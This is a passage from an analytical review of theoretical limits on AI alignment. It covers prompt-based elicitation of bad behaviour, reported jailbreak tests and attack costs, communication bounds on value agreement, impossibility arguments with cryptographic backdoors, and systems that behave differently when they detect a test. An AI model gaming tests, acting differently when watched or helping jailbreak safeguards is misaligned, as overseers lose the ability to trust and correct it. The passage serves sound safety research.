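Nobody can extract the two components from a real language model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, which had already gone through RLHF. For $P_-$ they further trained a copy on statements that express an unwanted trait, such as disagreeableness, and for $P_+$ they used the original chat model. On agreeableness, the divergence between the two stayed above about 20 per sentence, which gave $\beta\approx20$. Other measurements gave the values of $\beta'$ and $\sigma^2$ used above.

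A further experiment compared an ill-behaved stand-in with the chat model as both read more and more of the stand-in's text. According to the theory, the divergence between them should start near $\log(1/\alpha)$, fall by about $\beta$ with each sentence and then level off near zero. The fitted value of $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ was about 3, and the chat model's replies turned bad after roughly that many sentences. Adding a default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The researchers classified each reply by hand, based on its first sentence.

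These figures are rough. Wolf and colleagues estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 across the behaviours they examined, or an $\alpha$ between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-13}$. With the fitted ratio of 3, this implies a $\beta$ of at most 10, half the value from the direct comparison. They acknowledge that the stand-ins are not true components and that the fitted formula is only an upper bound.

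One would also expect this result without any mixture. Language models tend to continue a text in the style it began in, so a model given several disagreeable sentences may write another. Wolf and colleagues describe the behaviour of the pretrained model, the version before RLHF, in much this way.

They estimated a $\beta$ of only 1 to 2 for that earlier version, about a fifth of the chat model's value. From this they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and so perhaps easier to trigger. The formula allows this, giving 4.1 sentences for $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=2$ but 2.4 for $\alpha=10^{-9}$ and $\beta=10$. In their tests, however, the pretrained model gave bad replies after one sentence, when the chat model was still giving only good ones. Großmann cites a related argument by West and Aydin (2025) that the more sharply a model separates good from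 bad, the more easily an adversary can swap them.

As evidence for the mixture, Wolf and colleagues report that a simple classifier could tell from the internal representations of two Llama models whether a statement expressed the good or the bad side of a behaviour, with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. This is weak support, because a model has to represent the difference between politeness and rudeness to avoid rudeness reliably. The same accuracy would therefore be unsurprising in a model that no prompt could make rude. They also give a calculation that splits the model's next-token probabilities into good and bad parts, but the theorem needs a component that extends over whole texts.

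### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

The theorem requires a behaviour to have some chance of occurring. Almost any behaviour meets this condition, because language models ordinarily give every possible next token a probability above zero. The theorem's scope is narrower because it also requires an ill-behaved component that stays bad after every prompt. The abstract refers to this second condition only with the words "within the limits of this framework".

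Consider two chatbots. One makes *independent slips*, meaning that each sentence it writes is rude with probability 0.001, whatever came before. The other has *persistent moods*, meaning that it is rude throughout a text with probability 0.001 and polite throughout otherwise.

| | Independent slips | Persistent moods |
|---|---|---|
| The first sentence is rude | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The first three sentences are all rude | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
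| The next sentence is rude, after a rude one | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |

The theorem applies to the chatbot with persistent moods, and a single rude sentence in its prompt is enough to make it rude. It does not apply to the chatbot with independent slips, whose score is 0.998 after every prompt, so no prompt makes it ruder, although every sentence has a nonzero chance of being rude.

We can check which assumption fails. Suppose the chatbot with independent slips did contain a component of weight $\alpha$ that is always rude. With probability $\alpha$, the first $n$ sentences would all be rude because that component wrote them. The chatbot's total probability of writing $n$ rude sentences in a row is only $0.001^n$, so

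$$\alpha\le 0.001^n\quad\text{for every }n.$$

With three sentences, $\alpha$ can be at most $10^{-9}$, and with six it can be at most $10^{-18}$. No positive number satisfies the inequality for every $n$, so no such component exists.

A component that is only somewhat worse than neutral doesn't help. To keep its score below zero after every prompt, it would have to be rude more than half the time, so its long texts would be mostly rude. The probability that the chatbot with independent slips writes such a text shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so the component's weight must again be zero.

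Real chatbots adapt to their context, so they don't behave like the one whose slips are independent. But the example separates two properties that the abstract conflates. A test that samples only first sentences gives the same result for both chatbots, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions is not evidence for or against persistence. Training could also reduce persistence without making any sentence impossible, for instance by teaching a model to apologise and become polite again after a rude sentence.

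Wolf and colleagues' proof works under a weaker assumption than the one they state. The ill-behaved component has to behave badly only after the prompt that the proof constructs, so it may behave well after other prompts. The proof would still hold for a component that continues its own bad style but becomes polite after polite text.

The framework can also miss harm, because it scores one sentence at a time and some harm doesn't appear in any single sentence. Großmann cites Glukhov and colleagues (2025), who found that individually safe replies can add up to harmful information. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

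### Limited context, new weights and outside checks

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Wolf and colleagues note that their definitions can be restricted to texts of that length. The limit hardly matters for a component that persists. For example, with $\beta=10$ and room for 5,000 sentences, the guaranteed prompt fits into the window unless $\alpha$ is below about $10^{-21{,}700}$.

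The window matters more for the chatbot with independent slips. If no text is longer than 100 sentences, the inequality above only has to hold up to $n=100$, so the chatbot does contain an always-rude component, with a weight of up to $10^{-300}$. The components differ by about $\log 1{,}000\approx6.9$ per sentence. The formula then requires at least $690.8/6.9\approx100$ sentences to overcome the low weight, and about half a sentence more for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The prompt therefore doesn't fit into the window, which is consistent with the fact that no prompt can make this chatbot ruder.

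The theorem also applies only to a model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A developer who finds a successful attack can retrain the model. If the new model still has a persistent ill-behaved component, the theorem guarantees that another such prompt exists, but the old one may no longer work, and the new one may take a long time to find. Wolf and colleagues also leave aside methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. They recommend further work on these methods, partly because the theorem suggests that changing the model beforehand is not enough.

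Finally, the theorem covers only the language model. A product built on the model may also have filters, which may block a prompt that shifts the model towards its ill-behaved component, or block the reply to it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient filter can protect every possible language model. They concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways.

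### How much effort an attack takes

A short prompt can still be very hard to find. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about $10^{193}$ sequences of 45 words, roughly three sentences. Someone who had the ill-behaved component could use it to generate suitable text, but nobody has it in real applications. Wolf and colleagues answer that an approximate substitute was enough in their experiments, which used an open model they could retrain and tested for traits such as disagreeableness. How hard it is to get dangerous help from a well-defended product is a separate empirical question.

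The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests in which government researchers posed as attackers. For every system they tested, they found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that gets past safeguards across a range of malicious requests. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

This agrees with the pessimistic conclusion of Wolf and colleagues, but it doesn't confirm their explanation. The tests included products with outside checks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and an attack can succeed for reasons unrelated to a persistent component. The finding is also limited to the systems and testers so far, so it can't establish that every future system will have the same weakness.

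The time an expert needs to carry out an attack has changed a great deal. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about the same team's work, adds comparisons between types of request and between developers.

| What the testers compared | Quicker attack | Slower attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
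| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, a publicly known attack worked on the older system, but the testers had to develop their own for the newer one. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that it measured whether a model complies, not whether a novice could use the answer.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. Data from a public attack competition support this view, since differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. More capable models can even be easier to attack, for example when they understand a language that the weaker system monitoring them does not.

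Investment also explains why progress is uneven. Developers have concentrated on preventing biological misuse, and the institute found that models answered some other malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models with open weights remain especially hard to protect because users can remove the trained-in refusals and switch off any outside checks, and the developer can't repair copies that others already have.

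More recent tests also found large differences between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to do so for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A prompt that wasn't tested might still defeat those two models.

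An attack that takes a lot of work may still be worthwhile if it works for many requests. Seven hours of expert work can produce one universal jailbreak, which the attacker can reuse or share until the developer blocks it. The harm also depends on what the attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for comparing jailbreaks that can assist cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four questions: how much capability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of misuse the jailbreak permits, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first counts most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing new adds little danger. The forum advises against relying on the draft until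 the forum has considered comments.

Davies expects attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve, and thinks the problem is far from solved. The institute still sees value in defences that only delay misuse. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems can give governments and other defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

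## The cost of reaching agreement on many objectives

Safeguards can make attacks require a lot of resources, but aligning a system may also require a lot. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree about a list of objectives, and asks how long the conversation must be. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, revises the results and concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable".

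### How long two people need to agree

Nayebi builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. In it, two people start with the same *prior*, meaning that they agree on the probability of every possible state of the world. They then learn different things and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge (both know the estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

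Suppose a chatbot's advice about a medicine is safe only if the dose is right and the patient takes no conflicting drug, and each condition has an independent chance of one half. Ann knows that the dose is right, so she puts the chance that the advice is safe at one half. Ben knows that the patient takes a conflicting drug, so he puts it at zero. After Ann announces her estimate, Ben still says zero. Ann can then infer that the patient takes a conflicting drug, and she lowers her estimate to zero, so the two agree after exchanging only their estimates and not their reasons.

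In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asked how long such conversations last. He found that they can be short, although he had expected their length to explain why honest people keep disagreeing. Two people with a common prior can agree within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by exchanging about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ two-bit messages, however much each of them knows.

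Ann's announcement $p$ is her best guess about Ben's reply $q$, so the average reply to any given announcement equals the announcement. The average of $q^2$ therefore exceeds the average of $p^2$ by the average of $(q-p)^2$. As long as the two still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $\delta$, each message raises the average square by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Estimates between 0 and 1 have squares of at most 1, so the increases must stop after about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, which is 1,000 when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1.

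In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, though real conversations rarely go this way.

### From one question to many

In Nayebi's framework there are $N$ agents, human or artificial, and $M$ objectives. Applied to RLHF, the agents are the human raters and the AI systems, the objectives might be helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and the messages are ratings or comparisons. Each objective $j$ is a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state a value between 0 and 1. A state might be a prompt together with everything relevant about its context, and $D$ is the number of states. The agents reach agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

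$$\Pr\left(\left|E_i[f_j]-E_k[f_j]\right|\le\varepsilon\right)>1-\delta,$$

where $E_i[f_j]$ is agent $i$'s expectation of the objective at the end of the conversation.

Unlike Aumann and Aaronson, Nayebi lets the agents start with different priors, and he claims that ideal reasoners still always reach agreement. For each objective, the agents share their expectations and rule out states until a single prior fits everyone's beliefs. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure.

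The proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, somebody soon receives a surprising message and learns from it. This is true when agents share a prior, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has any private information, Ann's prior gives an objective an expected value of 0.9, Ben's gives it 0.1, and each knows the other's prior. Neither announcement surprises anyone, so they can repeat "0.9" and "0.1" forever. The guarantee therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as that the agents' combined information identifies the true state, or that they are willing to give up their own priors. Disagreements about values may often be impossible to settle with more information.

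### The minimum number of bits

Nayebi's most general lower bound is

$$\Omega\left(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The bound applies to every protocol, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. However, it is a worst-case result, meaning that the agents need this much communication for some objectives, states and priors. In Nayebi's proof, each objective has separate inputs, so nothing the agents learn about one helps them with another. The proof then adds up the communication required over the objectives and over pairs of agents.

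The table sets the unknown constant to 1, uses logarithms to base 2 and requires agreement within 0.01.

| Objectives | Agents | Minimum bits | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 133 | 17 typed characters |
| 5 | 100 | 332,000 | About 40 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 2 | 27 million | About 3 megabytes |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 6.6 trillion | Less than a terabyte |
| $2^{100}$ | 2 | $3\times10^{31}$ | A billion years at $10^{15}$ bits per second |

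Requiring agreement within 0.0001 only doubles these figures, and they remain manageable for a million objectives. They become unmanageable only when the number of objectives is enormous, as in the last row, where every combination of 100 yes-or-no features has its own objective.

The factor $N^2$ looks avoidable in many cases. If 100 people each know one number and want to agree on the average, they can choose one of themselves as coordinator, who collects the other 99 numbers and sends back the result. That takes 198 messages, far fewer than the 4,950 pairs of people. Aaronson's bound for a group with a common prior also grows only in proportion to $N$ if everyone communicates through one coordinator. A developer also may not need the AI systems to agree with each other, as long as each agrees with the people it serves.

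A further lower bound includes the number of states and the distance $\nu$ between the agents' priors:

$$\Omega\left(MN^2\left[D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\right]\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The bound applies to protocols in which a single bit can shift the odds between two states only by a limited factor, and in which the agents first construct a common prior by one particular method. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million states. With $\nu=0.5$, five objectives and two agents, the bound is then about 10 million bits. Much of the need for those bits comes from the restrictions on how the agents communicate, because 20 bits are enough to name one state out of a million.

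### What ideal and limited reasoners can achieve

For ideal reasoners, Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the number of messages:

$$O\left(MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right).$$

The first term covers finding a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement once the agents have it. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128.

The polynomial terms separating Nayebi's upper and lower bounds can be very large, though he calls the bounds closely matched up to those terms. For five objectives, two agents, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, the general lower bound is 133 bits, while the second term of the upper bound alone is 16 billion messages. Part of the gap looks easy to close, because Aaronson's bound contains $\delta$ where Nayebi's version contains $\delta^2$. Using Aaronson's bound would reduce the 16 billion to about 80 million.

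Real agents can't calculate exact expectations over a huge set of states. Nayebi therefore considers agents who can only draw samples and evaluate them. To interpret a message, such an agent has to simulate what the sender would have said in various states, which depends on what the sender made of the previous message, and so on back to the start. If every step needs $B$ samples, a conversation of $T$ messages needs about $B^T$. His upper bound on the time is

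$$O\left(M\,T_{N,q}\left(B^{\,N^2D\,\frac{\ln(3MN^2D/\delta_1)}{\ln(1/\alpha)}}+B^{\,\frac{9M^2N^7}{(\delta_2\varepsilon)^2}}\right)\right).$$

Here $T_{N,q}$ is the time that the agents, $q$ of them human, take to draw and evaluate one sample each. The agents add a little random noise of size $\alpha$ to their messages to hide sampling errors, and $B$ is at least $1/\alpha$. The chances of failing to find a common prior and of failing to agree afterwards are at most $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. (The paper appears to print the fraction inside the first logarithm upside down, which would make that exponent negative.)

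For two agents who already share a prior and want to agree on one objective, with all tolerances at one half and $B$ at 100, the second term is $100^{18{,}432}$, a number with almost 37,000 digits. Nayebi's own example also requires that nobody could tell the agents from perfect Bayesians. His estimate then has about 19 trillion digits, compared with 80 for the number of atoms in the universe.

These figures are upper bounds for one protocol, so they don't establish that agreement requires this much computation. They mostly reflect the computation needed to imitate a perfect reasoner by brute force.

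Nayebi proves one exponential lower bound for sampling protocols of this type. If two priors differ only about an event with a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about a million samples to notice. He lets the difference shrink exponentially as the number of states grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. With 30 states, it takes about 10 trillion samples.

But a disagreement that small hardly affects the criterion for agreement. Every objective lies between 0 and 1, so an event with a chance of one in 10 trillion can change an expectation by at most one part in 10 trillion. The two agents therefore agree well within any practical $\varepsilon$ before they send any message, unless one of them learns that the event has occurred. Nayebi cites the bound to support his claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". The bound gives a reason to expect that finite sampling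 will miss rare disasters, but it doesn't show that a system in training will find and exploit them, because the theorem doesn't include training.

### Why Nayebi recommends fewer objectives

Nayebi calls his general lower bound a "No-Free-Lunch" principle. Like the no-free-lunch theorems about learning, it covers every method: no way of communicating makes agreement cheap for every possible set of objectives. He adds that this "does not preclude lunch", and the advice he draws from it is practical:

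- Agree on a short list of objectives first, by consensus or by priority, and don't try to specify all human values at once. Some choices can be delegated or left until they come up.
- Concentrate testing on the states where failure would be most dangerous, because uniform coverage of a large state space is unaffordable.
- Design conversations of several rounds that exploit the structure of the task, where ordinary RLHF asks for a single judgement.

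In follow-up work, he proposes a short list of five objectives for *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The objectives are in strict order of priority, with the task itself last.

A short list of objectives requires less communication, but people still have to agree on what to leave out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what can happen to anything omitted. The advice about dangerous states is easier to accept, and it corrects a weakness in the criterion. If Ann and Ben disagree completely about how a chatbot should answer questions about nerve agents, but only one question in a million is about them, their overall expectations differ by at most one in a million. The disagreement shows only if they treat those questions as a separate objective.

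### Agreement is not the same as alignment

All agents in the framework evaluate the same function $f_j$ and disagree only about which state they are in. If Ann wants the lamp on and Ben wants it off, they are not trying to estimate the value of the same function. They could define one objective as Ann's satisfaction and another as Ben's, and agree perfectly about both, but they would still have to decide what to do with the lamp, which is the aggregation problem again.

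Agents can also agree on a poor answer. Suppose two coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both say one half, so they agree immediately, although together they have enough information to be certain. Aaronson states that his analysis ignores whether the agents' expectations match reality. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) identifies a condition under which agents who agree are also close to the estimate they would make by pooling everything they know. Roughly, each person's information must add less when more of the other person's information is already known. The coins violate this condition because seeing one is useless without seeing the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that under this condition Aaronson's protocol achieves accuracy within $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^3$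 bits, and that other protocols can need as few as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Without such a condition, seeking agreement can be a bad way to make decisions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. The conversation can be arbitrarily long even when a better protocol would need only a few bits. On harder problems, the reward from agreement can fall exponentially with the number of bits the problem requires.

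The criterion is also symmetrical. It counts equally as success whether the assistant comes round to Ann's view or talks her into its own.

### Shared structure and trained networks

The factor $M$ depends on the objectives being unrelated. If a million objectives are weighted sums of the same 20 known features, with the same weights, Ann and Ben only have to agree on 20 weights. They may need even less, since Nayebi notes that the framework can also represent agreement about which action is best. Two people who weigh a thousand considerations differently could then settle for agreeing on which of two replies to choose.

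If agreement is the only requirement, a problem that is hard for ideal agents can be easy for real ones. This undermines his case for studying ideal agents, which is that whatever is hard for them can only be harder for real ones. Aaronson observes that two agents who ignore all their evidence and always answer "one half" agree without exchanging a message. An assistant that adopts Ann's estimate agrees with her after one message. Aaronson excludes such shortcuts by requiring a good-faith effort to reason like a Bayesian, but when the alignment target is what Ann wants, deferring to her may be the right behaviour.

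Training also changes a network's weights directly, so developers don't have to persuade the network with evidence. They can then copy the weights to a thousand machines, which will agree with each other from the start.

A simple counting argument does apply to trained networks. Recording a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes at least $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ bits, so a million unrelated numbers take at least 5.6 million bits, whatever system stores them. That is about 0.7 megabytes, less than many photographs. The bound doesn't measure the effort of getting people to supply the numbers, which would be far greater than the effort of transmitting them.

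### When a cost amounts to an impossibility

Nayebi's theorems concern the resources needed to reach agreement, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns requirements that contradict each other. Nayebi shows that these resources are finite for any finite number of agents, objectives and states, and describes alignment as "tractable in principle".

A procedure that is certain to finish can still take too long to be usable. One that has to check every combination of $k$ yes-or-no features needs $2^k$ steps. At a billion steps per second, 30 features take about a second, 60 take 37 years and 90 take 39 billion years. A computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more features in the same time.

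That verdict would apply to alignment if every usable method required exponential resources for the objectives people actually have, at the accuracy they need. Nayebi's results do not show this. His exponential lower bound covers only sampling protocols and concerns differences too small to affect agreement. His general lower bound covers every protocol but grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes exponential only if that number does. Nobody can hold $2^{100}$ unrelated values, since a human brain has only about $10^{14}$ connections to store them in. A person's judgements about that many situations must follow from a much shorter description, though finding it may be very hard.

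## Arguments that combine several theorems into a general impossibility

Nayebi studies one obstacle, the resources needed to reach agreement. Other writers combine several obstacles and conclude that alignment as a whole cannot be achieved. They differ considerably in how much they prove and how far they take the conclusion.

### Yao's paradox and five barriers

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that using machine learning to make AI perfectly safe is self-contradictory, a problem Yao calls the *enumeration paradox*. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules that good behaviour requires. If somebody could, they would write an ordinary program instead. But a model learns rules from examples, and to be perfectly safe it needs examples that cover every rule in every context. Supplying those examples would require the complete list of rules that nobody can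 write.

The mistake is to demand complete coverage. Few people can define a cat, but almost anyone can label photos of cats, and a program trained on those labelled photos will recognise cats it has never seen. If the paradox were sound, no such program could exist. Yao supports the first premise by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, known for remarking that we know more than we can tell. This gap between recognising something and stating a rule for it is also why labelled examples are useful.

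The only part of the paradox that holds is the familiar point about inductive bias, that examples alone can't determine the right answer in every new case. That is a reason to doubt promises of perfection, but it doesn't make learning to be safe contradictory.

Yao then presents five barriers and says each is enough on its own to show that alignment is impossible. The table gives each formal claim and its support. In the table, $m$ is the number of yes-or-no inputs to a policy.

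| Barrier | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The parameters of robustly safe networks have measure zero, and training almost never reaches them | A faulty proof for the first part, and axioms that assume most of the second |
| Computational | Checking that a policy's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ is coNP-complete | A proof for $\varepsilon<2^{-m}$ |
| Statistical | Learning to avoid a disaster of probability $p$ takes more than $1/p$ real samples | A sketch |
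| Informational | The shortest description of a safe policy, $K(f_{\text{safe}})$, exceeds the capacity a feasible network has for safety rules | A sketch without figures |
| Dynamic | In highly capable systems, the changes that most improve capability generally reduce safety | A sketch |

**Geometry.** A set of measure zero has no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, so a random point misses it with probability 1. Yao's proof starts with a network whose safety margin is at least $\varepsilon$ and shows that some nearby network has a smaller margin, but that margin can still be larger than $\varepsilon$. The proof treats the margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so if one network's margin is strictly larger than $\varepsilon$, all networks with close enough parameters are also safe, and together they have positive volume.

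A network with one unit shows this. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the harm be $\max(0,\,wx+b)$. The network is harmless for every input whenever $b\le-|w|$. If $w$ and $b$ can each be anything from −1 to 1, a quarter of the possible networks meet this condition, and about 23% stay harmless even if the input is shifted by up to 0.1.

Yao also claims that the result extends to every positive error threshold. This can't be right, because at a threshold of 100% every policy counts as safe. The proof reverses an inclusion, treating the policies that meet a loose threshold as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. Yao's own simulation also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01, but the theorem implies that none should.

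The claim about training rests on three axioms. The first, a standard assumption, is that training starts from a random point drawn from a smooth distribution. The second is that the safe set is so thin that it has at least two dimensions fewer than the parameter space, or nearly so. The third is that training paths avoid sets that thin. But developers don't choose training paths at random, and a directed process can head towards a thin set, just as a ball in a bowl rolls towards the lowest point even though a single point has no volume.

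**Computation.** This is the best supported of the five. A problem is in the class coNP if one counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is "no". For the hardest of these problems, called coNP-complete, nobody knows a quick way to confirm every "yes". Yao constructs a policy from a logical formula so that it acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem. If the formula is false for any input, the error rate is at least $2^{-m}$, so the same argument works for any threshold below $2^{-m}$.

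Yao holds that practical requirements, such as an error rate of $10^{-9}$, fall within this intractable range for complex systems, but the proof suggests otherwise. The number $10^{-9}$ is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, and a computer can then check every input, at most $2^{29}$ (about 537 million), one by one. For larger $m$, the theorem does not cover a threshold of $10^{-9}$, and random testing can give strong evidence.

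According to a related theorem, no alignment method that preserves a model's capabilities can make safety easy to verify, because a policy might contain a cryptographic backdoor. In Yao's construction, the backdoor causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so testing ten random inputs would miss it about one time in a thousand.

**The other barriers.** Seeing a one-in-a-million disaster does take about a million random cases, but engineers seldom wait for real disasters. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and a language model can read about a reactor accident. Yao adds a learning-theory bound that assumes safe policies have measure zero, so this barrier isn't independent of the geometric one.

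For the informational barrier, Yao also counts policies. If exactly one yes-or-no function of four binary inputs is safe, it is one of 65,536. But a function can be one of that many and still be easy to write down, like the one that reports whether a four-digit binary number is even. Yao justifies the dynamic barrier only informally, by arguing that capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions.

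Yao is less absolute when discussing what developers should do, writing that the result "is not a declaration of impossibility". Developers can limit what systems can do, accept a risk they cannot rule out, or look for methods that don't depend on checking behaviour against a specification. These options make sense even if most of the theorems fail.

### A trilemma for human feedback

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim more narrowly that RLHF cannot be representative, tractable and robust at once. They imagine a laboratory whose judges in San Francisco find a direct reply helpful, while those in Tokyo find it rude. Collecting more varied opinions makes the reward model noisier. To control the noise, the laboratory holds the model closer to the majority's preferences, and the minority's view disappears again.

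Let $V_h(\pi)$ be the value that person $h$ gives to policy $\pi$, and let $\hat V(\pi)$ be the developer's estimate from the reward model.

- A policy is *ε-representative* if $\left|\mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)]-\hat V(\pi)\right|\le\varepsilon$.
- A method is *tractable* if the number of samples and the number of computing steps grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required precision.
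- A policy is *δ-robust* if, under a random disturbance such as an attack or a change in its users, its average value stays at or above a minimum $V_{\min}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

They state that no tractable method can achieve small values of both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ when the population and the range of disturbances are large enough. According to their bound, the number of operations is at least of the order

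$$\frac{\kappa\cdot 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\,\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the context, $n$ seems to be the size of the population and $\kappa$ is an unspecified constant. The thresholds they have in mind are $\varepsilon<0.01$ and $\delta<0.001$.

They write that they prove this, but they call the trilemma an "informal" statement and their calculations "complexity sketches", and the paper contains no proof. As stated, the definitions also allow a counterexample. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request, everyone values this at 0.3, and the required minimum is 0.2. The developer knows the average value exactly, no disturbance changes it, and the policy takes no training. All three conditions hold, though nobody would want the chatbot. A valid theorem would have to require a policy that people value more than refusal.

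The definition of representativeness doesn't capture the problem in San Francisco and Tokyo either, because it only covers whether the developer has estimated the average correctly, and an average can be accurate while a minority gets nothing. Estimating an average also takes fairly few samples. If people can report a number between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,400 is enough to get within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues say that global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 used in current practice.

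Their bound isn't always prohibitive. With $\kappa=1$, 50 dimensions, a population of a million and their two thresholds, it is about $10^{16}$ operations, which one modern AI chip can do in well under a minute. They give a range from $10^{16}$ to $10^{51}$, and the upper end is out of reach, but the difference depends almost entirely on $d$, which they don't measure. The bound also shrinks as the population grows, which is the opposite of what they need to show.

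The paper is more useful as a description of tradeoffs. Sahoo and colleagues suggest aligning systems with a core of about 30 values, such as human rights, testing against 100 realistic scenarios instead of every possible one, or devoting very large resources to a few critical systems. They want developers to document which compromise they chose. They also think current systems, with an estimated $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3, could improve a great deal before reaching any theoretical limit.

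### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable in general where it is defined, and that solving it would not be sufficient. He doesn't rely on one decisive theorem to make this case.

Besides disagreement between people, his case for the first claim includes changes in their values, which AI systems can help cause. People who get used to AI systems acting on their own may come to accept more of it, so a system can change the values by which they later judge it. The right action can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For example, a system might help a drug company with a harmless protein interaction, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on a similar one.

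To support the second claim, he cites theoretical limits and observed failures for each of verification, monitoring and training. The claim is consistent with his concession that developers may be able to solve narrow problems, for instance by limiting an agent to a list of approved actions.

He argues that rare failures can accumulate because systems are used many times and because a failure can spread, particularly if systems copy themselves or influence each other. He adds that competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment, which can raise the failure rate.

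The expected number of failures changes most when one failure can cause others. If each failure causes 0.9 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an expected total of ten. If each causes one or more, the expected total has no limit, and a low initial failure rate offers little reassurance unless someone can also stop the spread. Containment is valuable because reducing the average from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the expected total from ten to two.

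The third claim is that the alignment of individual AI systems doesn't carry over to the group they form. An AI assistant that helps one person comment on a planning proposal does nothing wrong, but a million such assistants can overwhelm the office that reads the comments. Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse by ethical criteria. He acknowledges that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

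The three claims are fallback positions, so they don't simply add up to one larger impossibility. The second assumes that somebody has specified a target, and the third assumes that a system meets it. If the first claim holds completely, the second has no target to apply to. Großmann still regards alignment as an important way to control risk, but wants governments and institutions to monitor harm continuously and become more resilient without waiting for a final solution.

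### Systems that pass every test

Two systems can give the same answers in every test and behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
2. A system's behaviour may depend on signs that a test is under way.
3. There are two different systems that behave identically in the tested situations and differently in some others.

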